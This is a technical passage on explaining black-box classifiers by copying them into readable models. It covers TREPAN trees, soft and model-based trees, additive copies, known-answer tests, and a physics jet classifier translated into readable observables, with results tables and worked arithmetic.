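Lists of rules of the form "if A and B, then approve" can also become very long. The lender's two-out-of-three policy takes three such rules: job and home, job and savings, home and savings. The version with 21 cues takes 352,716 rules. Craven's forerunner of TREPAN also produced rules, and he found that the longer a rule list grew, the harder it was to find inputs that no rule covered. A tree avoids this problem because it assigns a class to every input from the start, even when it has only one leaf.

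TREPAN begins by having the network label its own training examples, and these labels replace the true ones. The tree starts as a single leaf, and the program then expands one leaf at a time. To choose the leaf, it calculates

priority = share of inputs that reach the leaf × (1 − fidelity at the leaf)

Suppose 40% of inputs reach one leaf, where the tree agrees with the network on 90% of them, and 5% reach another, where it agrees on half. Multiplying each leaf's share of inputs by its rate of disagreement gives priorities of 0.04 and 0.025, so the program expands the first leaf first, even though the tree disagrees with the network more often at the second. This order, called best-first, matters because the analyst will usually stop growing the tree before it fully matches the network.

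An ordinary tree-growing program runs short of data as the tree deepens. If 300 patients start at the root and every test divides them evenly, each node has fewer than 20 after four tests. TREPAN avoids this by generating extra points for nodes with few examples and having the network label those points. It considered at least 1,000 points before choosing each test in the 1995 experiments, and at least 10,000 in Craven's thesis. Each generated point must satisfy all the conditions on the path from the root to its node. Within those limits, TREPAN draws each feature's value separately from that feature's distribution in the training data.

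Drawing the features separately breaks the links between them. In the lender's records, home and savings always coincide, but separate draws would also produce the four combinations of cues that never occur. TREPAN would therefore learn how the lender treats a home-owner without savings. The thesis version re-estimates the distributions at a node if a statistical test finds that the training examples there differ from those higher in the tree. Once the tree splits on home ownership, the new estimates would reflect that every home-owner on record has savings, and TREPAN would stop generating home-owners without them. Craven wanted the queries to follow the data because he expected that no small tree could match a network everywhere, and he preferred fidelity where real cases occur.

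TREPAN also uses an unusual kind of test, the m-of-n test, which holds when at least m of its n conditions hold. The lender's rule is 2-of-{job, home, savings}, so a TREPAN tree can express it with one test and two leaves, while a tree of single-cue tests needs six leaves. The 21-cue rule is 11-of-21, so it also takes one test and two leaves, while a tree of single-cue tests needs 705,432 leaves.

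TREPAN finds such tests by greedy search. It starts with the best single condition and adds others one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. The thesis version scores each candidate by its information gain, which is how much the test reduces uncertainty about the network's answer. If all eight combinations of the lender's cues are equally common, "has a job" gains 0.19 bits, "has a job or a home" gains 0.31, and "has at least two of job, home and savings" gains 1.00, which removes all the uncertainty. The search can reach the exact rule here because each step improves on the last. The thesis version also rejects any addition that does not significantly change how the test divides the inputs, so that tests don't grow for trivial gains.

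A leaf stops growing once it almost certainly contains only one class. To check this, the program sends query points to the leaf until one gets a different label or enough have received the same one. Craven sets the required number at z²(1 − ε)/ε, where ε is the share of other-class inputs that the analyst will tolerate and z is the normal cutoff for the chosen confidence level. The 1995 experiments set ε at 5% and confidence at 95%, which gives 52 points. The formula is slightly too lenient because it relies on a normal approximation. If exactly 5% of the inputs at a leaf belonged to another class, 52 draws would miss them all about 7% of the time, and it would take 59 draws to bring that below 5%.

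The analyst can also limit the number of tests in the tree. TREPAN grows the tree one expansion at a time, so it produces a series of increasingly large copies. The thesis version can return the copy with the highest fidelity on a separate set of cases.

### What TREPAN achieved

Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four two-class problems: diagnosing heart disease in 303 patients, predicting the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), and recognising protein-coding regions in DNA. They capped the trees at 15 tests. For comparison, they trained trees directly on the true labels with C4.5, a standard program. The table gives averages on cases held out from training.

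| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in C4.5 tree | Tests in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

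TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every problem, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoters. Craven and Shavlik also ran ID2-of-3, which learns trees with m-of-n tests from the true labels. TREPAN was more accurate than that too, so the m-of-n tests alone don't explain its advantage, and the network's labels and the extra query points must have helped.

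Counting tests exaggerates the difference in size, because an m-of-n test takes longer to read than a single question. TREPAN's average protein-coding tree has ten tests, which contain 36 conditions in total, still far fewer than the 155 in C4.5's tree. On the other three problems, though, TREPAN's trees contain more conditions than C4.5's.

The fidelity figures look high but can be misleading about what an analyst would learn from the trees. On the promoters, the tree agrees with the true labels (87.6%) more often than with the network it copies (85.7%). Because there are only two classes, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree. The network alone is right on about 8.7% of cases and the tree alone on about 5.7%. The network is wrong on 9.4% of cases, so the tree reproduces only about 40% of its mistakes. The corresponding share is about 58% for protein coding, 83% for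 voting and 90% for heart disease. An analyst who wants to know where the network goes wrong can therefore learn much more from the heart-disease tree than from the promoter tree.

Craven and Shavlik do not report how often the C4.5 trees agree with the networks. That figure would show how much of TREPAN's fidelity comes from copying the network and how much from both models being accurate. If a protein-coding network and a C4.5 tree made their mistakes independently, they would agree on about 85.5% of cases. Their actual agreement was probably higher, because both models tend to get the same difficult cases wrong. TREPAN's 92.4% fidelity is therefore less impressive than if unrelated classifiers agreed only half the time.

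In his thesis, Craven applied TREPAN to larger systems. For a telephone-fault problem, the original model was an ensemble of twenty networks with an average of 942 units and 10,839 weights and biases in total. He also copied a network that forecast exchange rates and one that controlled elevators. TREPAN needed no changes for each architecture because it used only the original models' outputs.

### Smoother sampling and softer tests

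TREPAN's m-of-n tests are difficult to use on problems with many features, according to Li, Song and colleagues (2022), who surveyed methods that combine neural networks with trees. Several later programs kept the queries but replaced the m-of-n tests with single-feature tests like those in C4.5. Others removed unimportant inputs from the network before growing the tree, or generated query points with a genetic algorithm and filtered out outliers.

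In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) changed how the program generates query points. They fit a mixture of normal distributions to the training data, so the synthetic points preserve relationships between features that TREPAN would break by drawing each feature separately. At each node, the program draws new points from the part of the mixture that satisfies the conditions on the path, has the original model label them, and picks the single-feature test with the largest gain. They prove that, as the number of points grows, the tree approaches the one that the same greedy procedure would build with unlimited data.

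This guarantee removes the effect of a small sample, but it doesn't ensure high fidelity, because a greedy procedure can choose badly even with unlimited data. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have either a job or a home but not both. If the four combinations are equally common, the lender approves half the applicants with a job and half of those without one, and the same is true of homes. Neither feature has any information gain on its own, so a greedy program ranks them no higher than an irrelevant feature, although a tree that tests both would reproduce the lender's decisions exactly.

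In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) replaced the usual test at each node with a weighted sum of all the features, converted into a probability of going right instead of left. Each leaf holds a probability for every class. A small change in any weight changes the output only slightly, so gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, can adjust all the nodes together instead of choosing one test at a time. Frosst and Hinton trained the tree on the original network's soft labels.

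They tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network had an accuracy of 99.21%. A soft tree with eight levels reached 94.45% when they trained it on the true labels and 96.76% when they trained it on the network's soft labels. These accuracies imply that the second tree's fidelity, the share of digits on which it agrees with the network, is between 96.0% and 97.6%. The two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which is at most 4.03% of the digits, and they must disagree on at least 2.45%, the difference between their accuracies.

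The soft tree is harder to read than TREPAN's. Its eight levels contain 255 nodes, each with a weight for every one of the 784 pixels. A reader can display one node's weights as an image and follow a single digit through eight such images, but can't summarise the whole tree in a few sentences. Li and colleagues describe this compromise as common, because they think conventional trees aren't expressive enough to approximate modern deep networks, and trees that borrow parts from neural networks give up readability for performance.

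### Trees with a linear model in each leaf

Another way to give a tree more capacity is to put a linear model in each leaf instead of a single answer. The tree's tests then divide the inputs into regions, and the weights in each region describe how the original behaves there. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares four algorithms that build such trees: SLIM, GUIDE, MOB and CTree.

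The programs differ in how they choose a test. SLIM tries every cut on every feature and keeps the one that most reduces the error of the linear models on either side. GUIDE fits one linear model at the node, labels each of its errors positive or negative, and checks statistically whether the sign depends on a feature or a pair of features. MOB and CTree check whether the linear model's weights would need to change with the value of some feature. MOB is better at detecting abrupt changes, and CTree is better at gradual ones.

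The originals in this study predict numbers, so Herbinger and colleagues measure fidelity with R², the share of the variation in the original's predictions that the copy reproduces. They generated artificial data from formulas with known interactions, where one feature changes the effect of another. For each formula, they trained an original on 1,000 points, copied it with all four programs, tested the copies on 500 more points, and repeated this 100 times. The table gives the average number of leaves and the average R² on the test points when the original was XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small trees.

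| Program | Smooth interaction | Subgroups | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 14.3 leaves, 0.991 | 4.0 leaves, 0.987 | 14.8 leaves, 0.976 |
| GUIDE | 14.2 leaves, 0.991 | 4.0 leaves, 0.987 | 14.5 leaves, 0.976 |
| MOB | 12.9 leaves, 0.991 | 14.6 leaves, 0.977 | 14.9 leaves, 0.975 |
| CTree | 14.1 leaves, 0.990 | 13.5 leaves, 0.956 | 15.1 leaves, 0.974 |

The formula with a smooth interaction is x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃, where each feature ranges evenly from −1 to 1. The effect of x₂ rises steadily from 1 to 7 as x₃ increases. A tree can only approximate this by dividing x₃ into bands and giving x₂ a fixed weight in each. With k equal bands, the copy leaves 0.15/k² of the variation unexplained, which is 15% with one band, just under 4% with two and less than 0.1% with sixteen. When the original was a linear model with the correct interaction, the experiment closely matched these figures, with an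 R² of 0.963 for two-leaf trees and 0.999 for trees with about sixteen leaves. For most purposes, the two-leaf tree is a better explanation, because it already shows that x₂ matters more when x₃ is high.

The subgroup formula gives x₂ a weight of 16, 8, 0 or −8 in four regions, which are defined by a yes/no feature x₃ and by whether x₁ is above its average. SLIM and GUIDE found exactly these four regions in every run with XGBoost as the original. MOB and CTree split on x₂ itself in 86% and 98% of cases and needed more than three times as many leaves. Their copies still had R² values of 0.977 and 0.956, so an analyst who saw only the fidelity would consider them good, even though they do not show the subgroups that determine how the original behaves.

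SLIM and GUIDE were more sensitive to the rule for when to stop splitting. With a stricter setting, they stopped at two leaves on the subgroup formula and their R² fell to 0.832. The trees also recovered the four regions less cleanly when the original was an additive model instead of XGBoost. In that case, SLIM averaged 8.6 leaves at the setting in the table.

Herbinger and colleagues measured stability by comparing pairs of trees that the same program grew in different runs. They used the Rand index, the share of input pairs that both trees put in the same leaf or both put in different leaves. On the formula that combines smooth interactions and subgroups, MOB and CTree gave more stable regions than SLIM and GUIDE. Herbinger and colleagues therefore recommend SLIM or GUIDE for finding subgroups and MOB or CTree for smooth interactions, but they note that a model with explicit terms for pairs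 of features may suit smooth interactions better than any tree.

The number of leaves in a copy depends on the type of model used in the leaves as well as on the original. In a further experiment, Herbinger and colleagues used SLIM to copy an XGBoost model of a formula with curved effects, and stopped splitting each branch once its R² passed 0.9. With straight-line models in the leaves, the trees averaged 19.8 leaves, and 61% of their tests only compensated for a curve that a straight line couldn't follow. When the leaves could contain flexible curves, the trees averaged about 1.9 leaves and tested only features that interact. An analyst who saw only the larger trees could easily conclude that the original treats about twenty groups of inputs differently.

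All of these datasets are artificial and have few features, and the original models were given the correct interactions in advance. The study therefore shows how the four programs behave when the original has learned a simple pattern well, but it gives little evidence of how faithfully they would copy a model trained on real records.

### One copying procedure on 60 datasets

In 2020, Unceta and colleagues tested their theory of copying, described in the previous section, on 60 datasets from UCI, a public repository of benchmark datasets. Forty-two have two classes and the rest have more. The original classifiers were of six kinds: a neural network, a random forest, AdaBoost and gradient-boosted trees (which both combine many simple models), and two support vector machines (SVMs), one with a flat boundary and one with a curved boundary. They put the datasets in alphabetical order, divided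 them into groups of ten, and randomly assigned one kind of original to each group. Each dataset therefore has only one original, so the results don't show how a different original would have fared on the same data.

The experiments copied each original classifier with a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model that converts a weighted sum into class probabilities) and a random forest. Each experiment was repeated 100 times. The query points were a million synthetic inputs, drawn uniformly and balanced between the classes. The trees grew until every leaf contained a single query point. Such a tree can have hundreds of thousands of leaves, so its success shows that tests on single features can reproduce the original, but doesn't show that a readable tree can.

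Across the 60 datasets, tree and forest copies were mostly about as accurate as the originals, while logistic regression results were more scattered. The copies reproduced bad originals as well as good ones. On a heart-ultrasound dataset, the neural network's accuracy was only 0.30, and the logistic copy matched it almost perfectly and had the same accuracy.

The table shows seven of the more informative results. The paper reports the disagreement on real data, while the disagreement on synthetic points is calculated from the paper's estimated accuracies using the product formula in the previous section.

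| Dataset | Original | Original's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Tree's disagreement, synthetic / real | Logistic copy's accuracy | Logistic copy's disagreement, synthetic / real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| energy-y1 | neural network | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1% / 0% | 0.78 | 19% / 23% |
| iris | random forest | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0% / 2% | 0.70 | 27% / 30% |
| musk-1 | linear SVM | 0.88 | 0.54 | 36% / 46% | 0.88 | 1% / 1% |
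| musk-2 | linear SVM | 0.96 | 0.50 | 37% / 50% | 0.96 | 0% / 0% |
| breast-cancer-wisc | AdaBoost | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0% / 0% | 0.93 | 32% / 6% |
| wine | gradient-boosted trees | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% / 0% | 0.94 | 23% / 8% |
| chess-krvkp | neural network | 0.99 | 0.89 | 4% / 11% | 0.91 | 3% / 10% |

### Reading the shape of a decision function from its copies

These results suggest that an analyst can learn about the shape of a classifier's decision boundary by seeing which model families can reproduce it, without reading the copies themselves. If a linear copy matches the original, the original's boundary must be nearly flat, however complicated the program that computes it. If a tree succeeds where a linear copy fails, the boundary must bend or have corners.

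On the energy-y1 dataset, for example, which concerns the heating needs of buildings, the tree matches the neural network almost perfectly, but the logistic copy disagrees with the network on 23% of the real buildings. With eight features and three classes, the logistic copy has only 27 parameters, which are fitted to a million query points. More points would hardly change it, so the error comes from its limited capacity. A linear model can't reproduce the network's boundary, which is not flat over the region that the analyst sampled.

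On musk-1, where the task is to recognise molecules that smell of musk, the logistic copy succeeds and the tree fails. The tree's failure is due to sampling error, rather than the lack of capacity that limited the logistic copy on energy-y1. A tree with no size limit can approximate a flat boundary as closely as needed, and this one grows until it fits all of its query points. It still disagrees with the original on 36% of the synthetic evaluation points, which must therefore be new to it. Unceta and colleagues suggest that a million points were too few for the musk datasets.

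A million points are far too few for a single tree to copy the original closely. A tree that divides its points evenly at every test runs out of points after about 20 tests, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. The molecules have 166 features, and the original adds up weighted contributions from all of them, so a path with 20 tests leaves at least 146 features untested. If the weights were all equal and each test halved the range of a different feature, the tree would agree with the original on about 60% of uniformly drawn points. The actual agreement was 64%, presumably because some features have larger weights than others. Averaging many trees that test different features should help, and the random forest's agreement on synthetic points was higher, at about 83%.

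Collecting more points is a poor check for sampling error here, because each doubling of the number of points allows only one more test on each path. By the same arithmetic, going from one million points to two million would raise the tree's fidelity by only about a quarter of a percentage point, and the analyst might wrongly blame the copy family. Comparing the error on old and new points reveals the problem immediately. The analyst can also use a tree to copy a made-up linear classifier with the same number of features and random weights. If the tree fails on that classifier too, its failure on the real one is no evidence of a complicated boundary.

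A copy that matches the original is therefore better evidence about the original's shape than one that fails, because the analyst has to rule out sampling error before drawing a conclusion from a failure. When the logistic copy matches the musk-1 original on 99% of inputs, the analyst knows that the original is close to linear there, however well the tree copy matches it.

Whether a copy succeeds also depends on which points it is tested on. On the breast-cancer data, the logistic copy disagrees with AdaBoost on 6% of the real tumours but on 32% of the synthetic points. AdaBoost's boundary is nearly flat around the real tumours but not elsewhere. Unceta and colleagues interpret this result and the one for wine as signs that the original models were more complex than the problems required. They may be right that a simpler model would be enough for such tumours, but AdaBoost's decision function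 is not linear.

The iris result shows the opposite danger, that a poor copy can make the black box's boundary look less flat near real data than it is. The logistic copy disagrees with the random forest on 30% of the flowers. But straight boundaries can separate the three species almost perfectly, and a linear model that did so would agree with the forest on roughly nine flowers in ten. The logistic copy did worse because it had to fit synthetic points from across the whole box, most of which resemble no flower. Refitting it to real or realistic flowers would show how much of the disagreement comes from the forest's boundary near the data.

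In the chess data, which describe endgame positions, both copies match the network on 96–97% of synthetic points but only about 90% of real positions. The random forest copy does no better, disagreeing with the network on 9% of real positions. Since three different model families fail by similar amounts, and only on the real data, the most likely cause is the choice of query points. Most features in this dataset are yes/no answers, which Unceta and colleagues converted to numbers before sampling uniformly between them. A point halfway between yes and no is not a possible position, so the copies learned a lot about how the network treats impossible positions but too little about how it treats real ones.

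## Known-answer tests: does the copy find what the classifier uses?

A copy can have high fidelity and still rely on the wrong features. This weakens the usual argument, given in *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026), that an analyst can interpret a copy in the original's place if it resembles the original closely enough. In the lender's records, a copy that uses only the second cue matches every decision, although the lender counts all three. The MOB and CTree copies in the previous section had R² values above 0.95 and still missed the subgroups that determined the original's behaviour.

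Researchers can test whether a copy identifies the right features only if they already know how the original classifier works. They can train the original on data generated from a formula they wrote, train it on real data in which they have planted a change, or build a flaw into it. In the first two cases, they know what the original should have learned, but it may have learned something else.

### Additive copies

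Much of this work uses additive copies, whose score is a sum of one curve per feature:

G(x) = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₚ(xₚ)

Here h₀ is a constant, and hᵢ gives the contribution of feature i at each of its values. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The analyst can add terms for pairs of features, such as h₁₂(x₁, x₂), but each is a surface rather than a curve. Terms for three or more features are difficult to draw.

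Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, fit such copies to neural networks. The copy learns from the network's scores, which for a classifier are log-odds. The fitting program chooses the curves that minimise the average of (F(x) − G(x))² over the training inputs, where F(x) is the network's score and G(x) is the copy's. Tan and colleagues tried both splines, which are smooth curves made of cubic pieces, and sums of many small decision trees that each test a single feature. To build the tree-based curves, the program takes the features in turn, fits a small tree to the remaining error, adds it to that feature's curve, and repeats the cycle. Trees follow sudden jumps better than splines do but are slightly more likely to fit noise.

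The copy's score for an applicant is the constant plus the height of each feature's curve at the applicant's value for that feature. If the scores are log-odds, a rise of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds. A feature with a flat curve makes no difference to the copy's score.

The curves can reveal trends that nobody intended. Tan and colleagues copied a network trained on 9,861 credit records, for which experts had specified whether each of 16 features should raise or lower the score. Fifteen of the curves matched the experts' directions. The other showed the score rising with the number of months since the applicant last opened a credit account, when it should have fallen. Tan and colleagues then varied this feature in the records and queried the network. The score rose for 70% of the records, so the curve matched the network's behavior for most applicants but not all.

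### When features interact

An additive copy can't express an interaction between features. Suppose the original's score is the product x₁·x₂, each feature is either −1 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. The score is 1 when the features match and −1 when they differ. For either value of x₁, the score averages zero over the two values of x₂, and vice versa. The best additive copy therefore has two flat curves and always returns zero. A reader would conclude that neither feature matters, even though together they determine the score.

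If the features take the values 0 and 2 instead, the best copy has a constant of 1 and two curves that each contribute −1 at 0 and +1 at 2.

| x₁ | x₂ | Original's score | Additive copy's score | Original minus copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

This copy reproduces two-thirds of the variation in the original's scores. In the copy's curves, raising either feature from 0 to 2 always adds 2 to the score. In the original, it adds 4 if the other feature is 2 and nothing if the other feature is 0. If both models approve applicants with scores above 2, they agree on every decision, even though the copy's curves show the wrong contribution for each feature.

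A pair term makes the copy exact in both examples. The model-based trees that Herbinger and colleagues compared instead handle interactions by splitting on one of the features involved.

### Recovering known curves

For their main test, Tan and colleagues wrote a formula with no interactions:

F₁ = 3x₁ + x₂³ − π^x₃ + exp(−2x₄²) + 1/(2 + |x₅|) + x₆·log|x₆| + √(2|x₇|) + max(0, x₇) + x₈⁴ + 2cos(πx₈)

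Each feature is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The data also include two features, x₉ and x₁₀, that have no effect. Tan and colleagues generated 50,000 examples and trained a large network with two layers of 512 units and a small one with a single layer of eight units. The formula's values ranged from about −6.6 to 8.7, and the root-mean-square error on new examples was 0.14 for the large network and 0.48 for the small one.

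The tree-based additive copies differed from these networks by 0.08 and 0.14 respectively, and their curves for the two irrelevant features stayed close to zero. In the copy of the large network, the other curves followed the formula closely, except where it changes sharply. In the copy of the small network, they followed only the formula's general shape.

These departures from the formula could be faults in the copies or in the networks. To find out which, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2023) trained an additive model directly on the true values, as reported in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, an expanded version of the study. Its error was only 0.02, so additive curves can represent the formula almost perfectly. A copy's curves therefore probably depart from the formula because the network does.

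We can also use the errors to estimate how much of the large network's inaccuracy is visible in the copy. The copy's error against the formula was 0.12, and the network's was 0.14. Because the formula has no interactions, the network's squared error should be roughly the sum of the error in its curves (0.12²) and the interactions it wrongly introduced (0.08²). The copy shows only the error in the curves, which is about 70% of the network's squared error.

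Tan and colleagues also used the curves to predict where the networks would go wrong. On points where the large network's curves departed from the formula, its error rose from 0.14 to 0.17. On points where the small network's curves matched the formula, its error fell from 0.48 to 0.42. Both changes are in the predicted direction but modest.

A second formula adds three interactions: x₁x₂, |x₃| raised to the power 2|x₄|, and the secant of x₃x₅x₆. The additive copies now differed from the large network by 0.35. For any fixed value of x₁ or x₂, the product x₁x₂ averages zero, so it did not appear in the curve for either feature. Its root-mean-square size is 1/3, so if the network learned it fully, it accounts for about nine-tenths of the copies' squared error. From the fidelity figure alone, an analyst could tell that something was missing, but not what.

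The second interaction did change the copies' curves for x₄. Averaged over x₃, the interaction equals 1/(2|x₄| + 1), which peaks sharply at x₄ = 0, and the curves have the same peak. A reader can't tell from the curves that the peak depends on x₃.

*A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021) more directly addresses the doubt about what a network has learned. It replaces opaque models with ones whose additive structure researchers can read, including synthetic models whose size and interactions they control. They can then compare an explanation with each feature's actual contribution to the model.

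### Planted changes and planted flaws

Real data have no known formula, but researchers can add a known effect to them. Tan and colleagues took 17,000 records from a bike-hire scheme and added 1 to the target value wherever humidity was between 55 and 65. They then retrained the network and copied it again. The new humidity curve had the expected bump in that range.

In another test, they trained a network on pneumonia patients after sorting some measurements into bands, as doctors do when they call a temperature "normal" or "high". The copy received the same patients' original measurements and the network's scores, but not the bands. Its curves for blood oxygen and breathing rate had steps at the edges of the bands. (The next section describes a related check on police risk scores, made with an auditing method called Distill-and-Compare.)

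Correlated features gave a less clear result. Tan and colleagues doubled the number of rentals wherever the temperature was between 15 and 18. The records also contain a "feeling temperature", which has a correlation of 0.988 with the actual temperature. The copy's curves for both temperatures showed a bump, although the researchers had used only the actual temperature to decide which rental counts to double.

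The copy may be right here, because the network itself may have used both temperatures. When two features are nearly identical, training does little to make a network rely on only one. The curves can't show whether it used both, because the copy would fit the scores almost as well with the whole bump in either curve. An analyst could query the network while changing one temperature and holding the other fixed, but many of those inputs would describe weather that never occurs.

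Researchers who plant a flaw in the original model know that it is there. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* uses this design. For each kind of clinical model, it covers two outcomes, "death" and "death or dependency", with one clean model and three flawed versions for each outcome. The language model took a median of 16 minutes and 12 tool calls to audit a model by queries. None of its calls was an attempt to look inside the model, and no error message exposed the planted flaw.

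A test like this has to count the flaws that the auditor finds, because a copy can have high average fidelity and still miss a flaw. Suppose a flaw shifts the log-odds by 1 for 5% of patients. A copy that missed the flaw but was otherwise perfect would differ from the classifier by only 0.05 on average, well below the 0.126 average for the language model's copies.

### Other explanations of the same networks

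Additive curves can also come directly from the network, without a copy. Partial dependence sets one feature to a chosen value in every record, averages the network's predictions, and repeats this for other values. Shapley values divide each prediction among the features, and averaging a feature's Shapley values at each value of that feature gives a curve. Analysts can also build curves from gradients, which measure how fast the prediction changes as a feature changes.

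Partial dependence did as well as the copies on the formula without interactions, and the methods gave broadly similar curves on the one with interactions. Both formulas use independent features. On real data, the copies were more faithful. For a network that predicted loan scores, the tree-based copy had a typical error of 1.74 in reproducing the network's output, compared with 3.85 for partial dependence, 4.83 for averaged Shapley values and 5.93 for gradients. On bike hire, the errors were much closer, at 0.92 for the copy, 0.94 for partial dependence and 0.96 for Shapley values. This comparison favours the copies because the fitting program adjusts all their curves together to minimise this error.

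Tan and colleagues argue that no single additive explanation is right when the original model contains interactions, because each method divides them among the features in its own way. The copies' greater fidelity therefore doesn't make their treatment of interactions the correct one. Reducing an explanation to one curve per feature also loses accuracy. Shapley values predicted bike hire with an error of 0.37 before they were averaged into curves, about the same as the network's 0.38, and 1.02 afterward.

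Tan and colleagues also compared additive copies with trees by how well they predicted the true values. The first two rows of the table give root-mean-square errors, where lower is better. The other rows give the AUC, where higher is better. The AUC is the percentage of pairs, one case from each class, that a model puts in the right order.

| Dataset | Network | Additive copy | Additive copy with pair terms | Tree copy |
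|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike hire (error) | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Loan scores (error) | 1.91 | 2.35 | 2.13 | 2.66 |
| Magic (AUC) | 94.06 | 90.75 | 90.75 | 91.44 |
| Pneumonia (AUC) | 82.18 | 82.24 | 82.23 | 79.38 |
| Credit (AUC) | 79.37 | 79.42 | 79.44 | 78.19 |

Interactions matter for bike hire, presumably because the rush hour affects demand only on working days. The tree captures them as well as the pair terms do, but it has to be large. A tree with 64 leaves had an error of about 1.0, no better than the plain additive copy, so the tree that reached 0.60 must have more than 64 leaves. On the pneumonia and credit data, the additive copies predict as well as the network, and the trees do worse.

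### Translating a physics classifier

Additive copies use the same features as the original, so they are little help when those features are pixels. In *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2020) instead looked for quantities that physicists understand and that could be used to reproduce a neural network's decisions.

Their original network classifies jets, the narrow sprays of particles produced in a collision. The signal jets come from W bosons and usually contain two clusters of energy, while the background jets come from single quarks or gluons and usually contain one. The network takes each jet as an image of 32 by 32 cells. Physicists had already designed six quantities, or observables, for this task. A second network that used only those six had an AUC of 0.9504 on simulated collisions, compared with 0.9531 for the image network.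 Faucett and colleagues wanted to know whether the small gap meant that the image network was using information physicists had overlooked.

The AUC can't show whether two classifiers make the same decisions. Suppose classifier A gives two signal jets scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two background jets 0.6 and 0.1. Classifier B gives the same signal jets 8 and 5 and the background jets 3 and 6. Each scores the signal jet higher in three of the four signal–background pairs, so both have an AUC of 0.75. But A scores the second signal jet below the first background jet, and B scores it below the second background jet, so they order only two of the four pairs the same way.

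Faucett and colleagues call this share the average decision ordering, or ADO:

ADO = share of signal–background pairs (x, x′) for which (f(x) − f(x′)) · (g(x) − g(x′)) > 0

Here f and g are the two classifiers' scores. An ADO of 1 means the classifiers order every pair the same way, including any pairs they both get wrong, and 0.5 means their orderings are unrelated.

Unlike fidelity, ADO doesn't depend on the classifiers' thresholds, the scores above which they label an input "signal". It depends only on how they order inputs by score. If f and g put all inputs in the same order, then for any threshold on f there is a matching threshold on g that separates the inputs in the same way, even if one score runs from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 100. But the classifiers may not use matching thresholds, so a high ADO doesn't guarantee that their labels agree. A later section covers this problem.

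The search for readable observables works as follows:

1. Train a network on the observables chosen so far.
2. Collect the signal–background pairs that this network and the image network order differently.
3. Among those pairs only, find the candidate observable whose ordering agrees most often with the image network's.
4. Add this observable to the set and repeat until the ADO is close enough to 1.

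The candidates were 7,545 "energy flow polynomials". Each one multiplies the shares of the jet's momentum in a group of cells by the angles between those cells, then adds up the products over many such groups. An exponent on the momentum shares sets how strongly the energetic cells count, and an exponent on the angles sets how strongly wide angles count.

The image network only guides the choice of observables. The readable network trains on the true labels. It has three hidden layers, so a reader can understand its inputs but not how it combines them. *Creating Simple, Interpretable Anomaly Detectors for New Physics in Jet Substructure* (2022) uses the same search to imitate an anomaly detector, and *Learning to Identify Semi-Visible Jets* (2022) applies it to jets in which some particles would escape detection.

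Starting from the physicists' six observables, the search added a seventh that emphasises energetic particles at small angles to each other. This raised the readable network's AUC to 0.9528, which matches the image network's within the margin of error. But the ADO stayed at 0.971, so the readable network became more accurate without its decisions getting any closer to the image network's. Two classifiers this accurate would agree on about 91% of pairs even if they made their mistakes independently. By the same arithmetic as for TREPAN, the readable network reproduces about 72% of the image network's misordered pairs with six observables and about 70% with seven.

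The observable the software chose was also one of several nearly equal answers, as with the lender's one-cue copies. On the disputed pairs, the top-ranked observable agreed with the image network 62.07% of the time. The third-ranked, which counts the particles in the jet, agreed 62.05% of the time and raised the AUC to 0.9525. Faucett and colleagues suggest that the top-ranked observable describes W jets better and the particle count describes the background better, with similar effects on the decisions.

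The evidence better supports a broader conclusion, that closing the gap with a single candidate seems to require information that theorists' preferred observables exclude. These observables stay the same when a particle splits in two or emits another with very little energy. The best candidate of this kind ranked 5,531st and raised the AUC only to 0.9507.

Faucett and colleagues also ran the search from almost nothing, with only the jet's mass and its momentum across the beam.

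| Observables added | AUC | ADO with the image network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9119 | 0.926 |
| 1 | 0.9382 | 0.957 |
| 3 | 0.9476 | 0.969 |
| 5 | 0.9504 | 0.971 |
| 7 | 0.9528 | 0.974 |

Five additions matched the AUC of the physicists' six observables, and seven matched that of the image network. When a comparison search used the true labels instead of the network's scores, its AUC never rose above 0.951. Some background jets look just like W jets, so no classifier can order every pair correctly. A search guided by the labels keeps returning to pairs like these, while one guided by the network concentrates on pairs that a good classifier can order. The network's scores therefore provided useful information that the labels alone did not.

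The seven chosen observables look different from the physicists' six. Five of those six are ratios, and the candidates included no ratios. The candidates also included four times as many observables of the kind theorists avoid as of the kind they prefer, so chance may explain why the first three chosen were all of the kind they avoid. Because the search adds one observable at a time, it can miss a pair that is useful only in combination, just as a greedy tree program misses the rule "a job or a home but not both".

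## Audits of scoring and detection systems in use

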